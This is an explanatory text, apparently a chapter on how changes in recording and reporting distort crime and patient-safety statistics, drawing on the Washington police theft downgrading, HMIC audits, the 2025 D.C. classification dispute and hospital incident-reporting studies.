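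Before the appointment, a month with 100 more large thefts tended to have 124 more small ones. Afterwards it had only 31 more, and even that link was too weak to distinguish from chance. A Chow test measures whether two separate lines fit the data much better than a single line:

F = [(E − E₁ − E₂) ÷ 2] ÷ [(E₁ + E₂) ÷ 44]

E is the sum of squared errors around the single line, and E₁ and E₂ are the sums around the two separate lines. The 2 is the number of extra coefficients, and the 44 is the 48 months minus the four coefficients in the two lines. If the relationship had not changed, F would exceed about 5 only 1% of the time. F was 86.4, so the single line left nearly five times as much squared error as the two lines.

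The test's result is less certain than it appears, because the test treats the months as independent when each month's error resembled the previous month's, as Seidman and Couzens acknowledged. The break is still plain in their graphs, and they tied it to a known event instead of searching the data for the date with the largest change. It is hard to see how Nixon's programme could have deterred large thefts more than small ones, since in many cases nobody knows the size of a theft until the police have valued the goods.

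The fitted lines also allow a rough guess at how many thefts were downgraded. In the first half of 1971, the police recorded about 634 large thefts a month. The later line implies about 1,780 small thefts a month, for a total of roughly 2,410. Under the earlier relationship, about 890 of these would have been large. If downgrading explains the whole gap, officers were recording some 250 large thefts a month as small, or 29% of those that should have been recorded as large. Seidman and Couzens made no such estimate and thought a precise one impossible.

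For burglary, the paper reversed the logic. Large thefts were now the suspect series, so if officers were also downgrading burglaries, the two series should have kept moving together. They largely did (F was about 10), and the paper concludes that officers downgraded burglaries too, though less often. This is its weakest step, because a real fall in property crime would also make burglaries and large thefts decline together. For robbery, the relationship shifted more (F was about 23), and the test was inconclusive.

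### The complaint books

When a newspaper published an early version of the analysis, the police offered another explanation. Station houses had kept complaint books for minor civil matters such as dog bites, and officers had often entered petty thefts there, especially those of $5 or less. These entries never reached the central records. In November 1969 Wilson ordered an end to the books, and stations phased them out. Small thefts would then have risen in the statistics even if officers valued property as before.

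This explanation can be tested, because thefts worth between $5 and $50 should have been largely unaffected. Seidman and Couzens subtracted the thefts under $5 and found almost the same pattern in the rest, possibly starting a little later. The correlation between the series with and without the smallest thefts was 0.989. Their check doesn't cover any thefts above $5 that officers also put in the complaint books. If there were many, the guess of 250 downgraded thefts a month is too high.

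The dispute suggests a general test for downgrading. Officers who downgrade an event move it across a threshold without removing it from the record, so the counts on the two sides of the threshold should move in opposite directions:

| What changes | Above the threshold | Below the threshold | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer events occur | Down | Down | Down |
| Staff downgrade events | Down | Up | Unchanged |
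| Minor events enter the record for the first time | Unchanged | Up | Up |
| Staff stop recording events of every size | Down | Down | Down |

The test cannot distinguish a real fall in incidents from a general failure to record them. It also misses downgrading that happens at a steady rate throughout the data.

Where the record includes values, a growing cluster just below the threshold is a second sign. A cluster alone is weak evidence, because shops often set prices like $49 anyway. It becomes suspicious if it grows after the threshold starts to matter, while events far below the threshold stay as common as before. One can look for the same signs around the diagnosis codes that determine hospital payments and the harm thresholds in AI laws. If an AI developer promises fewer "severe" incidents, a rise in incidents graded just below "severe" is a reason to reread the individual reports.

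Seidman and Couzens also looked more casually at 29 other cities, most of which showed nothing unusual. In Baltimore, large and small thefts moved in opposite directions during the last four months of data, and patrolmen told the *Baltimore Sun* that commanders' pressure to reduce the crime rate had led to downgrading. Atlanta, Chicago, Cleveland, Oakland and Seattle showed a similar pattern at some point between 1962 and 1971. For those five, no known event indicated in advance when to look for a change, and a search through nine years of figures from many cities will turn up some odd stretches by chance.

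In January 1973 the FBI began counting thefts of any value in its Crime Index, instead of only those of $50 or more. Officers no longer had a reason to record a theft as worth $49, so researchers could no longer use the cutoff to detect the practice.

### Auditing the record

A record audit tests the classifications directly. Auditors reapply the recording rule to a sample of cases and compare their decisions with the original ones. Wilson announced one in October 1971 after meeting with Nixon, and the police hired the consulting firm Ernst & Ernst to do it.

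The firm sampled thefts that officers had valued at between $35 and $65. In the year to June 1970, 41% of the sample fell below $50. The share rose to 54% the next year and 64% the year after. When the auditors estimated the values again, they found 74 errors among 440 thefts. Of these, 64 had made the theft look less serious and nine had made it look more serious. Of the thefts recorded below $50, 27% belonged above it, while 4% of those recorded above $50 belonged below it. Honest mistakes in valuing stolen goods should be more evenly balanced.

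Even so, the audit could not show that downgrading had increased under Wilson. Its first year began in July 1969, a month before his appointment, so it had almost no earlier period for comparison. Errors also became easier to detect in the last year, when reports started to include the victim's valuation beside the officer's. This may be why the auditors found 38 errors that year and only 13 the year before.

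A larger gap lay outside the sample. The *Washington Post* found that police had filed no written report on almost 40% of citizens' calls about major crimes. An audit that starts from written reports misses all of these calls, so auditors who want to find them must start from the calls themselves. Neither kind of audit can find victims who never called. Researchers need a survey to find them.

In England and Wales, Her Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary (HMIC) carried out a much bigger exercise between February and August 2014. HMIC's *Crime-recording* describes an examination of each force's leadership, systems and staff skills, and of how it applied the national counting rules. HMIC's *Victims let down by poor crime-recording* adds that inspectors visited all 43 forces. They concluded that the police had failed to record 19% of the crimes reported to them, or more than 800,000 a year,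 according to Russell Webster's *Why can't we record crime accurately?*

Inspectors could establish that a recording decision was wrong more easily than they could establish why an officer had made it. In one case, social services reported that a father had bruised his seven-year-old son with a wooden spoon, and the force recorded no crime. Public Sector Executive reports that HMIC rejected claims that officers were pressured to manipulate figures. Yet in HMIC's survey of more than 17,000 officers and staff, 39% of those who made recording decisions reported performance and other pressures. In their response, *Police will work to ensure that the reporting and recording of crime* (2014), the police chiefs of the NPCC cited workload and "target culture" as well as poor understanding of the rules.

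Some forces, including Kent and Merseyside, began making improvements soon after the inspectors' visits. The Crime Prevention Website's *HMIC publishes its report on crime recording* predicted that better counting would raise recorded crime in some categories, while the independent crime survey was still showing falls. Recorded violence did rise while the survey showed a fall, but better recording explains only part of the divergence that Francis and Walby found.

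With audits from before and after a change, researchers can correct the count:

true ratio = recorded ratio × (share recorded before ÷ share recorded after)

The police recorded 81% of reported crime in 2014 and, according to the later inspection review, about 92% by 2024. If reported crime had stayed constant, recorded crime would have risen by 14% (0.92 ÷ 0.81 ≈ 1.14). Auditing 400 randomly chosen cases in each period would give a correction for this change with a margin of error of about 6%, precise enough to detect a 20% fall in crime but not a 3% one.

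The correction works only if both audits use the same definition and cover the stage at which recording changed. It cannot account for changes in victims' willingness to call. If an audit is announced, staff may record more carefully while they expect it and relax afterwards. An auditor can reduce this problem by sampling cases that staff completed before they knew about the audit.

### Washington in 2025

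In August 2025 President Trump declared a crime emergency in Washington, took temporary control of its police and dismissed their figures showing a fall in crime as phony. The dispute that followed centred on a threshold much like the old $50 line. The department's public daily crime report covered only nine serious offences, so an incident classified as anything else did not appear in it.

For the House Oversight Committee's *Leadership Breakdown* (2025), Republican staff interviewed eight current and former district commanders. The report accuses the police chief, Pamela Smith, of pressing them to lower crime classifications. One commander said he had reported a shooting in which nobody was hit as assault with a dangerous weapon, an offense included in the daily report, and a superior told him to change it to endangerment with a firearm, which was not included. Another had found an apparent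 burglary, with a television missing from the wall, classified as unlawful entry and theft. The first commander also said Smith had told a colleague of his that she would bring in somebody who could control crime in the district, a threat close to the one attributed to Jerry Wilson in 1969. Smith announced her resignation shortly before the committee's report came out.

House Oversight Democrats' *Exposing the False Claims Justifying the Trump Administration's Attacks* (2025), a staff rebuttal based on the same interviews, quotes commanders who denied any pressure to downgrade. One thought that most endangerment cases would previously have counted as unlawful discharge of a weapon, a lesser offence, so the new category had not taken them from the assault figures. The rebuttal also cites emergency room admissions, gunshot sensors and surveys of residents as evidence that crime had fallen since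 2023.

These accounts conflict less than their authors suggest. The commander who described the shooting also testified that crime was well below its 2023 level. NOTUS's *Inspection Finds 'Systemic Breakdown' in D.C Police's Crime Reporting* reports that homicides, the anchor outcome, kept falling. Crime probably fell, and downgrading may have made the fall look larger.

Jeanine Pirro, the Trump-appointed US attorney for Washington, reviewed nearly 6,000 police reports, interviewed more than 50 witnesses, and concluded that the police had misclassified a significant number of reports. The Democrats' rebuttal cites a leaked draft of her findings that gives little support to the firearm allegation. The draft lists six misclassified endangerment cases, none of which belonged under assault with a dangerous weapon, and ten aggravated assaults that did belong there. Those counts do not cover burglaries,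 which were also allegedly downgraded.

According to the Associated Press reporter Michael Kunzelman, Pirro also argued that Trump had reduced crime even more than the figures showed, because earlier crime had been higher than reported. Her conclusion follows only if the police classified crimes more accurately after the intervention than before.

According to *Washington crime stats system experienced a 'systemic breakdown' of internal controls* (Fields, 2026), neither the House nor Pirro found grounds for criminal charges. In May 2026 the department announced that it had put 13 officers on leave in its own investigation. Two of them had left the force by late July.

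In *The Metropolitan Police Department's Crime Data Reporting Processes and Data Reliability Controls* (2026), the D.C. Office of the Inspector General examined the department's safeguards instead of its past figures and found a "prolonged, systemic breakdown" between 2015 and 2025. The department had disbanded its independent review unit around 2013 and never replaced it. Authorised users could change the offence on an approved report without alerting the officer who wrote it. The software logged such edits, but nobody routinely checked the logs.

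Auditors could use those logs to compare how often users lowered and raised classifications before and after Smith became chief. The logs would not show decisions that superiors made before an officer entered the report, and commanders said much of the pressure came at that stage. Comparing emergency calls with the resulting reports would also help. In August 2025, a supervisor ordered three burglary calls filed under one case number, believing they concerned one event, and the mistake was discovered only because a dispatcher questioned it.

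The inspector general recommended regularly comparing calls with crime reports. The department declined, arguing that call operators are not trained to classify crimes and that differences should be expected. The inspector general replied that the comparisons were meant to find calls missing from the crime reports, not to treat every difference as an error. The department agreed to set up a new review unit, which it expects to be fully operational at the start of 2027. If the unit corrects downgraded burglaries and assaults, the published figures for those offences could rise that year without any increase in crime.

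## Why can a hospital with more reported incidents be the safer one?

A hospital learns of many errors only if the people who made or noticed them speak up, and staff who fear blame may keep quiet even if nobody has told them to lower the figures. A ward where staff admit mistakes freely can therefore look more dangerous than one where they hide them. A hospital can also look worse because it tests patients more thoroughly and finds complications that staff elsewhere miss and so cannot report, however open they are.

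### Nurses who admit mistakes

Amy Edmondson (1996) began the research for *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* expecting better-led hospital teams to make fewer drug errors. The paper opens with a heart patient who was receiving lidocaine instead of heparin. By the time a nurse noticed, at least six health professionals had shared responsibility for the patient's care. Any of them could have caught the error, and whoever did could have reported it or quietly changed the bag.

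Trained investigators looked for such errors in eight randomly chosen units at two urban teaching hospitals. For six months they read patients' charts and visited the units every day, and collected confidential written reports from staff. They counted preventable errors that harmed a patient or could have. The rate ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 per 1,000 patient-days. Separately, 159 of the 289 nurses, doctors and pharmacists who received a survey answered questions about their unit's leadership and working relationships.

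The units with better leadership had more detected errors. Edmondson used rank correlations, which run from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. A unit's rate of detected errors had a correlation of 0.74 with its nurse manager's coaching and 0.76 with its members' view of the unit's performance. Either the better units made more mistakes or their members were more willing to reveal them.

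The best evidence for willingness to report comes from how the investigators learned of each error. Coaching had a correlation of 0.79 with errors known only from voluntary reports, but 0.31, which was not statistically significant, with errors that also turned up in the charts. Sicker patients don't seem to explain the pattern. Adjusting for severity of illness made the link slightly stronger, and unpreventable drug reactions, which should also be more common among frail patients, showed no link with leadership. A second researcher, who had seen neither the survey nor the error figures, observed all eight units and ranked them by how openly people discussed mistakes. His ranking closely matched the error rates, apart from one unit.

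Eight units is a very small sample, though. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation of 0.74 runs roughly from 0.07 to 0.95, and chance could also explain the gap between 0.79 and 0.31. The survey's direct measure of willingness to report had a weaker correlation with detected errors, 0.55, which was not statistically significant. The well-led units also didn't have fewer errors in the charts, so the study offers no direct evidence that they were safer. Edmondson acknowledged that researchers can rarely separate actual errors from detected ones in a real workplace.

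In *Secret Errors Kill* (Harvard Magazine, 2001), she said that openness depends more on small groups of four to 20 people, and especially on particular doctors and nurse managers, than on the hospital as a whole. A nurse in one of the harsher units said she was made to feel "like a two-year-old who had been bad". The probability that an error gets recorded can therefore differ between wards of the same hospital. If the hospital moved patients from a punitive ward to an open one, it would record more errors even if neither ward changed. The same would happen at an AI developer that moved work to a team whose members report problems more freely.

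### Comparing England's hospitals

In 2003 England's National Health Service (NHS) began collecting reports in a central database, the National Reporting and Learning System (NRLS). Staff could report any event that harmed a patient or could have done so. Researchers could then test the link between reporting and openness on a much larger sample than eight units, although they had to compare whole hospitals rather than individual units.

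In *Trends in healthcare incident reporting and relationship to safety and quality data* (2009), Hutchinson, Young and colleagues analysed 18 months of reports from all of England's acute hospitals. Hospitals with higher reporting rates scored better on safety culture in the NHS staff survey and had better risk management ratings, but their death rates were not lower after allowing for the deaths expected among their patients.

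Slips, trips and falls also made up a smaller share of the reports from high-reporting hospitals. Falls are hard to overlook, so even a hospital with poor reporting probably records many of them. Suppose two hospitals each report 200 falls, but one reports 400 other incidents and the other 800. Falls make up 33% of reports at the first hospital and 20% at the second, which may be better at reporting problems that are easier to ignore. Researchers can look for this pattern in any incident log, but they can't rely on it alone, because a hospital that made more drug errors would show it too.

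Reports to the NRLS later passed a million a year. Howell, Burns and colleagues (2015), in *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?*, examined 148 hospital trusts, the organisations that run NHS hospitals. In 2011 the median trust reported 5.87 incidents per 100 admissions. Howell and colleagues compared each trust's rate with other information about it:

| Compared with a trust's reporting rate | Rank correlation | Statistically significant? |
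|---|---|---|
| Staff say the trust encourages reporting | 0.26 | Yes |
| Staff say the trust tells them about incidents | 0.23 | Yes |
| Staff say the trust punishes those involved | −0.18 | Yes |
| Staff reported an incident in the past month | 0.18 | Yes |
| Staff saw an incident in the past month | 0.09 | No |
| Patients' ratings of their care | 0.09 | No |
| Legal claims per bed | −0.15 | No |
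| Deaths, adjusted for patients' risk | −0.01 | No |

The link with openness holds in this larger sample, but it is weak. A correlation of 0.26 accounts for only about 7% of the variation in trusts' rankings (0.26² ≈ 0.07). Some of the rest must reflect real differences in safety, but nobody can tell from the reports how much.

Reporting may still be related to safety, despite the result in the last row. Hospitals record nearly every death, but illness causes most of them, and Howell and colleagues cite research that found only a weak link between a hospital's adjusted death rate and its share of avoidable deaths. An anchor outcome must be recorded reliably and must also change with the harm being measured. Murder meets both conditions for violent crime, while total hospital deaths meet only the first. With 148 trusts, the margin of error on each correlation is about 0.16 either way, so the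 analysis could also have missed a weak link.

The paper's conclusion that trusts with more reports faced fewer legal claims is also doubtful. Its correlation between the two, −0.15, could easily be due to chance. When Howell and colleagues looked only at reports of actual harm, they found more of these reports at trusts with more claims.

Trusts with more doctors per bed had fewer reports of harm, which Howell and colleagues suggest may reflect safer care. But doctors file fewer reports than other staff, so some of the difference may come from which staff were there to report.

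At the time, England's hospital regulator was already using reporting rates to assess hospitals, but Howell and colleagues advised against judging safety this way. A high rate is at best a weak sign of an open culture. A regulator that treated a high rate as a sign of danger would give hospitals a reason to discourage reporting, while rewarding high rates would encourage them to file many trivial reports.

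### The more you look, the more you find

Looking more closely for a problem can distort how often it appears to occur, even if everyone reports honestly. Researchers call this surveillance bias. Elliott Haut and Peter Pronovost of Johns Hopkins University warned about it in a 2011 article, which HealthExec summarised in *JAMA commentary*. Their example was deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot that usually forms in the leg and can kill if it travels to the lungs. Some doctors scan high-risk injured patients for clots even without symptoms, while others consider this unnecessary and wait for symptoms. Hospitals that scan routinely will find more clots, including some that would never have caused symptoms. Haut pointed out that a high clot rate could therefore come from a hospital that fails to prevent clots or from one that finds and treats them early.

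Two years later, Bilimoria, Chung and colleagues, including Haut, tested this argument on American hospitals in *Evaluation of surveillance bias and the validity of the venous thromboembolism quality measure* (2013). They used data on quality and facilities at 2,838 hospitals and Medicare claims for 954,926 patients who had undergone one of 11 major operations. They divided the hospitals into four groups by how often each scanned for clots. The last row below is calculated from the other two.

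| | Hospitals that scanned least | Hospitals that scanned most |
|---|---|---|
| Scans per 1,000 patients | 32 | 167 |
| Clots per 1,000 patients, adjusted for risk | 5.0 | 13.5 |
| Clots per 100 scans | 16 | 8 |

The recorded clot rate rose steadily from the group of hospitals that scanned least to the group that scanned most, where it was 2.7 times as high. If the true rates were equal, the capture probability in the hospitals that scanned most would have been 2.7 times that in the hospitals that scanned least.

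But the true rates may have differed. Sicker patients are more likely to develop clots and to get scans, so the hospitals that scanned most may have treated more of them. Bilimoria and colleagues adjusted for patients' risk, but they had to use insurance claims, which leave out much of what a doctor sees at the bedside. Differences in risk that the adjustment missed would have had to make clots 2.7 times as common to explain the whole gap.

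They also compared hospitals by features associated with quality, such as accreditations. The best quarter gave the recommended preventive treatment to 95.5% of patients and had a clot rate of 6.4 per 1,000, while the worst quarter treated 93.3% and had a rate of 4.8. This fits surveillance bias, since better hospitals may also look harder for clots. However, if treatment halves a patient's risk, treating an extra 2.2% of patients would lower a hospital's clot rate by only about 2%. The best quarter's measured rate was a third higher, which could be due to more careful scanning or to large, well-equipped hospitals tending to take difficult cases.

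The hospitals that scanned most found half as many clots per scan, which suggests that they were also scanning patients with weaker signs of a clot. If doctors everywhere had scanned only patients who seemed likely to have a clot, and some hospitals had more such patients, the number of clots per scan should have been similar across hospitals. The calculation is rough because one patient may have several scans, and it doesn't rule out some real difference in risk. Together, the results make surveillance bias very likely but do not show how much of the gap it explains.

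Haut and Pronovost's main remedy was to standardise the search for clots, with guidelines on which patients to scan, by what method and how often. Where that costs too much, they suggested checking what care the patients who developed clots had received. A hospital could report, for instance, the share of these patients who hadn't received the recommended preventive treatment. Extra scanning would add patients to both the numerator and the denominator, so it would distort the result less, though the share wouldn't show how many clots occurred.

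The issue became more urgent because Medicare was about to link hospitals' pay to such measures. A hospital could then improve its score by scanning less and leaving clots undetected.

An AI developer creates the same bias when it checks more conversations for misuse. It can correct for this by reporting incidents per conversation checked, but only if it picks the conversations at random. If it starts with the most suspicious ones, incidents per check will fall as it checks more, much as clots per scan did.

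### How few errors reach the record

Edmondson had no complete count of errors to compare with the reported ones. Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2015) came much closer to a complete count in *What are incident reports telling us?*, a study of two teaching hospitals in Sydney. They audited 3,291 patient records and found 12,567 prescribing errors, such as a wrong drug or dose. Staff had filed incident reports for only 1.2 of every 1,000. The researchers also watched 180 nurses give 7,451 doses of medicine and saw at least one error in 2,043 of them. Staff had reported none of these errors.

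Most of the prescribing errors were minor, but 539 were serious enough that they could have harmed a patient. Macquarie University, where Westbrook works, gives the number at each step. Staff noticed 118 of the errors and reported seven, which splits the capture probability in two:

share noticed × share of noticed errors that staff report = 21.9% × 5.9% = 1.3%

Staff may have noticed some errors without writing anything in the patient's record. If so, they noticed more than 21.9% and reported an even smaller share of what they noticed.

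Li, Badgery-Parker and colleagues (2024), in *Paediatric medication incident reporting*, later repeated the exercise at two Australian children's hospitals and found similar proportions.

| Prescribing errors | Found at audit | Noticed by staff | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could have caused harm (Westbrook and colleagues) | 539 | 118 (22%) | 7 (1.3%) |
| Potentially serious (Li and colleagues) | 2,224 | 580 (26%) | 25 (1.1%) |
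| Harmed a child (Li and colleagues) | 40 | 7 (18%) | 4 (10%) |

When the capture probability is this low, a small change in how often staff report errors has a large effect on the count. If staff at the Sydney hospitals had reported 12% of the serious errors they noticed, instead of 6%, reports of serious errors would have doubled, but more than 97% of all serious errors, including those staff missed, would still have gone unreported.

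Noticing errors and reporting them can also change separately. Staff at one of the children's hospitals noticed a larger share of prescribing errors than staff at the other, but the two hospitals' reporting rates did not differ. In the last row of the table, staff reported more than half of the errors they noticed, so severe consequences may encourage people to report, though seven errors are too few to be sure.

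In Sydney, the hospital with more incident reports had fewer prescribing errors at audit, so it was safer in at least one respect. This isn't evidence of a general rule, because with only two hospitals the two rankings would disagree half the time by chance. Westbrook and colleagues concluded more cautiously that report counts are an unreliable way to compare risk within a hospital or between hospitals.

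### Harm that hospitals did not count as harm

Hospitals can learn about harm from sources other than voluntary reports, including their own reviews of patient records. The inspector general's office at the US health department (HHS OIG) therefore asked whether hospitals had captured harm by any method. It started with 299 harmful events from an earlier study of 770 Medicare patients discharged in October 2018. Its report, *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* (2025), concluded that hospitals had missed half of those events.

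According to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*, 154 hospitals answered questions about 266 of the events. They had captured 94, or 35%, and missed 49%. The inspector general could not tell whether they had captured the remaining 16%, so the true share missed is between 49% and 65%. Hospitals were no better at capturing severe harm than temporary harm. They found most of the 94 events by reviewing records or monitoring patients in real time.

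In 46% of the missed events, staff did not consider what had happened to be harm, often because the hospital defined harm narrowly. The inspector general recommended that federal agencies work towards common definitions. If a wider definition had led hospitals to record all of these events, the number captured would have risen from 94 to about 154, a 64% increase with no change in the patients' care.

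HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012) estimated that hospitals' incident reporting systems captured only 14% of harmful events. Hospitals may have improved since then, but the 35% also includes other kinds of surveillance, so studies that measure capture can have a break in series too.

The share of hospitalised Medicare patients who suffered harm changed little, from 27% in October 2008 to about 25% in October 2018, according to HHS OIG's *Adverse Events in Hospitals* (2022). If the share of harm that hospitals captured had risen from 14% to 35% between those dates, the harm in their own records would have more than doubled.

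### England replaces its database

Definitions, software and staff habits all changed at once when England replaced the NRLS. According to NHS England's *Overview of patient safety event recording systems*, the old database had accumulated about 30 million records since 2003. Its replacement, Learn from Patient Safety Events (LFPSE), opened in July 2021 and receives about 3 million a year. Hospitals switched at different times until 2024, so for about three years neither database had a complete national count.

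NHS England, which runs the system, stopped publishing official statistics from the old database after October 2022 and resumed with the new one in April 2025. Its *NRLS to LFPSE transition report* (2026) later covered the gap, using more than 10 million records from the two systems. But figures from the two databases still aren't comparable, because the new one has different categories and definitions.

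The old system, for instance, combined physical and psychological harm in one grade, while the new one grades them separately. NHS England has so little confidence in the psychological grades that it left them out of its figures for early 2026, according to *Patient safety event data quarterly publication*. An error that distressed a patient without injuring them might have counted as harm under the old system but appear under "no physical harm" in the new one. The share of incidents recorded as causing harm could then fall even if patients suffered just as much.

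The new series has already had further changes. NHS England's *Quarter 4 2025/26 (January, February, March 2026)* reports that 75 organisations used two versions of the definitions in the same quarter. Statisticians also had to correct the previous quarter's rates for ambulance services. According to NHS England's *Quarter 3 2025/26 (October, November, December 2025)* (2026), they had left out two months of patient contacts, so they divided three months of incidents by roughly one month of contacts, which would make the rates about three times too high.

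Because hospitals switched at different times, an analyst could link the old and new figures by comparing each hospital's count just before its own switch with its count just after. If a hospital went from 500 incidents a month to 600, dividing its later figures by 1.2 would put them on the old scale. This works only if the hospital's safety stayed the same around the switch and the new system had its full effect on reporting immediately. Neither is certain. Hutchinson and colleagues found that hospitals' reporting rates kept rising after they joined the old database, which is a reason to doubt the second assumption. If staff take as long to get used to the new database, a correction based on the first month will be too small, and the later growth in reporting will look like an increase in harm.

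## How do patient-safety researchers measure harm without incident reports?

Researchers can look for harm in patients' medical records instead of relying on voluntary reports. Doctors and nurses write these records to treat patients, so much of the evidence exists whether or not anyone files an incident report. In retrospective record review, trained clinicians read a random sample of records after the patients have left and count the injuries caused by their care. When England replaced its reporting database, the new categories did not change what reviewers could find in patients' notes. Reviewers also find harm that staff don't report. Among 288 patients at a British hospital, reviewers found 26 harmful events, none of which appeared in incident reports, according to the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality's *Monitoring Patient Safety Problems* (2013).

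### The Global Trigger Tool

Reading every page of every record takes too long for routine use. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement, an American non-profit organisation, therefore developed the Global Trigger Tool, in which reviewers scan each record for triggers, or clues that care may have injured the patient. Griffin and Resar (2009), in *IHI Global Trigger Tool for Measuring Adverse Events*, give instructions for using it. The procedure has six steps:

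1. The hospital draws a random sample of records of discharged patients.
2. A reviewer, usually a nurse, scans each record for 53 triggers, such as emergency dialysis or pneumonia that began in hospital.
3. On finding a trigger, the reviewer reads the surrounding notes to decide whether care caused an injury. A patient may need dialysis because of a badly chosen drug or simply because of kidney disease.
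4. A doctor checks the reviewer's findings.
5. The reviewers grade each injury from E, temporary harm that needed treatment, to I, death.
6. The hospital calculates a rate:

harm rate = confirmed harmful events ÷ patient-days × 1,000

Suppose reviewers find six harmful events among 20 patients who spent a total of 120 days in hospital. The rate is 50 per 1,000 patient-days, or 30 per 100 admissions. If the hospital then discharges patients sooner and the same six events occur over 100 days, the rate per 1,000 patient-days rises to 60 while the rate per 100 admissions stays at 30. Griffin and Resar's tool reports both rates, along with the percentage of admissions with at least one harmful event.

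Reviewers count unintended physical injuries that required extra monitoring, treatment or time in hospital, or that killed the patient. They leave out psychological harm and harm from care that staff failed to give, according to *Impact of adverse events on patient outcomes*, a study of a Japanese intensive care unit. A policy that led doctors to miss fewer diagnoses might therefore barely change the measured rate of harm.

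Small samples also limit what a hospital can learn. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement's *IHI Global Trigger Tool (UK version)* (2008) recommends reviewing ten records every two weeks and states that, after about twelve rounds, the average will differ from that of a much larger sample by 4% or less. This is plausible only if 4% means 4 percentage points and describes a typical error rather than a maximum. If 25% of patients suffer harm, the standard error in a sample of 120 is √(0.25 × 0.75 ÷ 120), or about 4 percentage points. That is 16% of the harm rate, so a hospital couldn't reliably detect a 20% improvement by comparing two such samples.

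Trigger tools also miss events and raise false alarms. In *Evaluating Interventions to Make Healthcare Safer*, Benning (2011) cites a British study in which a trigger tool found fewer than 1% of prescribing errors and at most half of the serious ones. In the research she reviewed, at most 38% of triggers pointed to a real problem. She considers the tools better suited to following one hospital over time than to comparing hospitals, as long as the information in the records doesn't change much. *Variation in detected adverse events using trigger tools* cites studies in which the share of patients harmed ranged from 7% to 40%, and the share of that harm reviewers judged preventable ranged from 6% to 83%.

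### Ten hospitals in North Carolina

Landrigan and colleagues used the tool to test whether American hospitals had become safer after a decade of safety campaigns. In *Temporal trends in rates of patient harm resulting from medical care* (2010), they sampled 100 admissions per quarter from ten North Carolina hospitals between 2002 and 2007. A team of nurses from the hospitals and another from outside both read the records in random order, so if they became stricter as they went along, the change would affect early and late years about equally.

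The hospitals' own reviewers found 588 harmful events in 2,341 admissions, or 25 per 100. The rate per 1,000 patient-days fell by an estimated 1% a year, with a 95% confidence interval from a 6% annual fall to a 4% annual rise. Over the five years from 2002 to 2007, that is anything from a 27% fall (0.94⁵ ≈ 0.73) to a 22% rise (1.04⁵ ≈ 1.22). The result therefore rules out a halving of harm, but not a smaller but still worthwhile improvement. The outside reviewers found a decline in preventable harm that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06).

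Landrigan and colleagues found little evidence of widespread improvement. But they had no comparison group of hospitals without safety campaigns, so they couldn't tell whether the campaigns had failed or had prevented a rise in harm. An evaluation of a single programme needs a comparison group even more, because it must separate the programme's effect from everything else that changed.

### The Safer Patients Initiative

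The Safer Patients Initiative was a British programme to make whole hospitals safer. Its second phase, from March 2007 to September 2008, gave 20 hospitals an average of £270,000 each, along with training and support. Among other things, participating hospitals introduced scoring systems to identify deteriorating patients, promoted hand-washing and sent managers on safety rounds of the wards. The programme aimed to reduce harmful events by 30% and deaths by 15%.

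Benning, Dixon-Woods and colleagues (2011), in *Multiple component patient safety intervention in English hospitals*, compared nine participating hospitals with nine similar hospitals that did not take part. Their method, difference-in-differences, compares the change in one group with the change in the other. As a ratio, it is:

programme effect = (after ÷ before, participating hospitals) ÷ (after ÷ before, control hospitals)

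Anything that multiplies both groups' figures by the same amount cancels out of the ratio between them, whether it is a real improvement across the country or a change in recording. For instance, if a new form doubles the share of infections that every hospital records, the ratio stays the same.

| | Participating hospitals, before and after | Control hospitals, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| MRSA infections per 100,000 bed-days | 17.8 → 6.8 | 17.4 → 4.3 |
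| *C. difficile* infections per 1,000 bed-days | 1.37 → 0.66 | 1.26 → 0.77 |
| Pneumonia patients scored for severity | 2.0% → 41.7% | 1.9% → 21.4% |
| Harmful events per 100 records reviewed | 3.0 → 0 | 4.4 → 3.5 |
| Deaths among patients in the review | 10.3% → 6.1% | 17.3% → 21.4% |

Infections with MRSA, a bacterium that resists common antibiotics, fell by 62% in the participating hospitals and by 75% in the control hospitals. The ratio is therefore 0.38 ÷ 0.25, or about 1.5, meaning the participating hospitals improved less. For *C. difficile*, a bowel infection, the ratio of about 0.8 favours the programme. Neither difference was statistically significant. Benning and colleagues attribute much of the general improvement to national policies that encouraged similar measures at the same time, and they acknowledge that they might have reached a different conclusion without control hospitals.

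At participating hospitals, the sample contained seven harmful events in 237 records from before the programme and none in 122 records from afterwards. If the programme had no effect, the probability that all seven would fall in the earlier records is about 5% (0.66⁷). Deaths diverged more between the two groups (p = 0.043), but the researchers had set their threshold at 0.01 because they were testing so many outcomes. They also judged fewer than 8% of the deaths avoidable, too few for better care to explain the divergence.

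The programme may still have helped. The estimated effect on severity scoring was a doubling of the odds, with a 99% confidence interval from 0.4 to 11.1, which leaves room for a large benefit. The control hospitals were also adopting many of the same practices, so the comparison measures only what the programme added, not what the practices themselves achieved.

Reviewers who expected the programme to work could have biased the results even with control hospitals. To limit this, clerks photocopied the records and removed names and years, and the researchers mixed up the order in which reviewers read them. In a check of 1,154 records from the evaluation of the first phase, the main reviewer recognised the hospital in 1% of cases and the period in 14%. The records arrived over several years, so the researchers couldn't shuffle them completely. They adjusted for the date of each review in case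 practice or fatigue had changed the reviewer's judgments. The adjustment mattered most for prescribing errors.

Blinding can't correct for changes in what staff write down. The evaluation counted recorded checks of patients' breathing rates, so a nurse who began recording checks she already made would appear to have improved. Recording also rose at the control hospitals, and the comparison at least kept the researchers from crediting the programme with the whole increase.

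Few evaluations were this careful. Benning reviewed 245 studies of complex safety programmes and found that 175 (71%) had no control group measured over the same period.

### When Medicare stopped paying for infections

Record review is expensive, so researchers often turn to billing data, which hospitals produce anyway. These data are much less useful when a policy ties money to the billing codes. In October 2008 Medicare, the American public insurer for older people, stopped paying hospitals extra to treat certain conditions patients acquired during their stay, including catheter infections.

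Medicare pays hospitals a fixed sum for each type of case, and a complication can move a patient into a higher-paying category. Under the new rule, a listed complication could do this only if the patient already had it on arrival. A hospital could reduce the number of hospital-acquired infections on its bills by preventing them, leaving off their codes, or marking them as present on admission.

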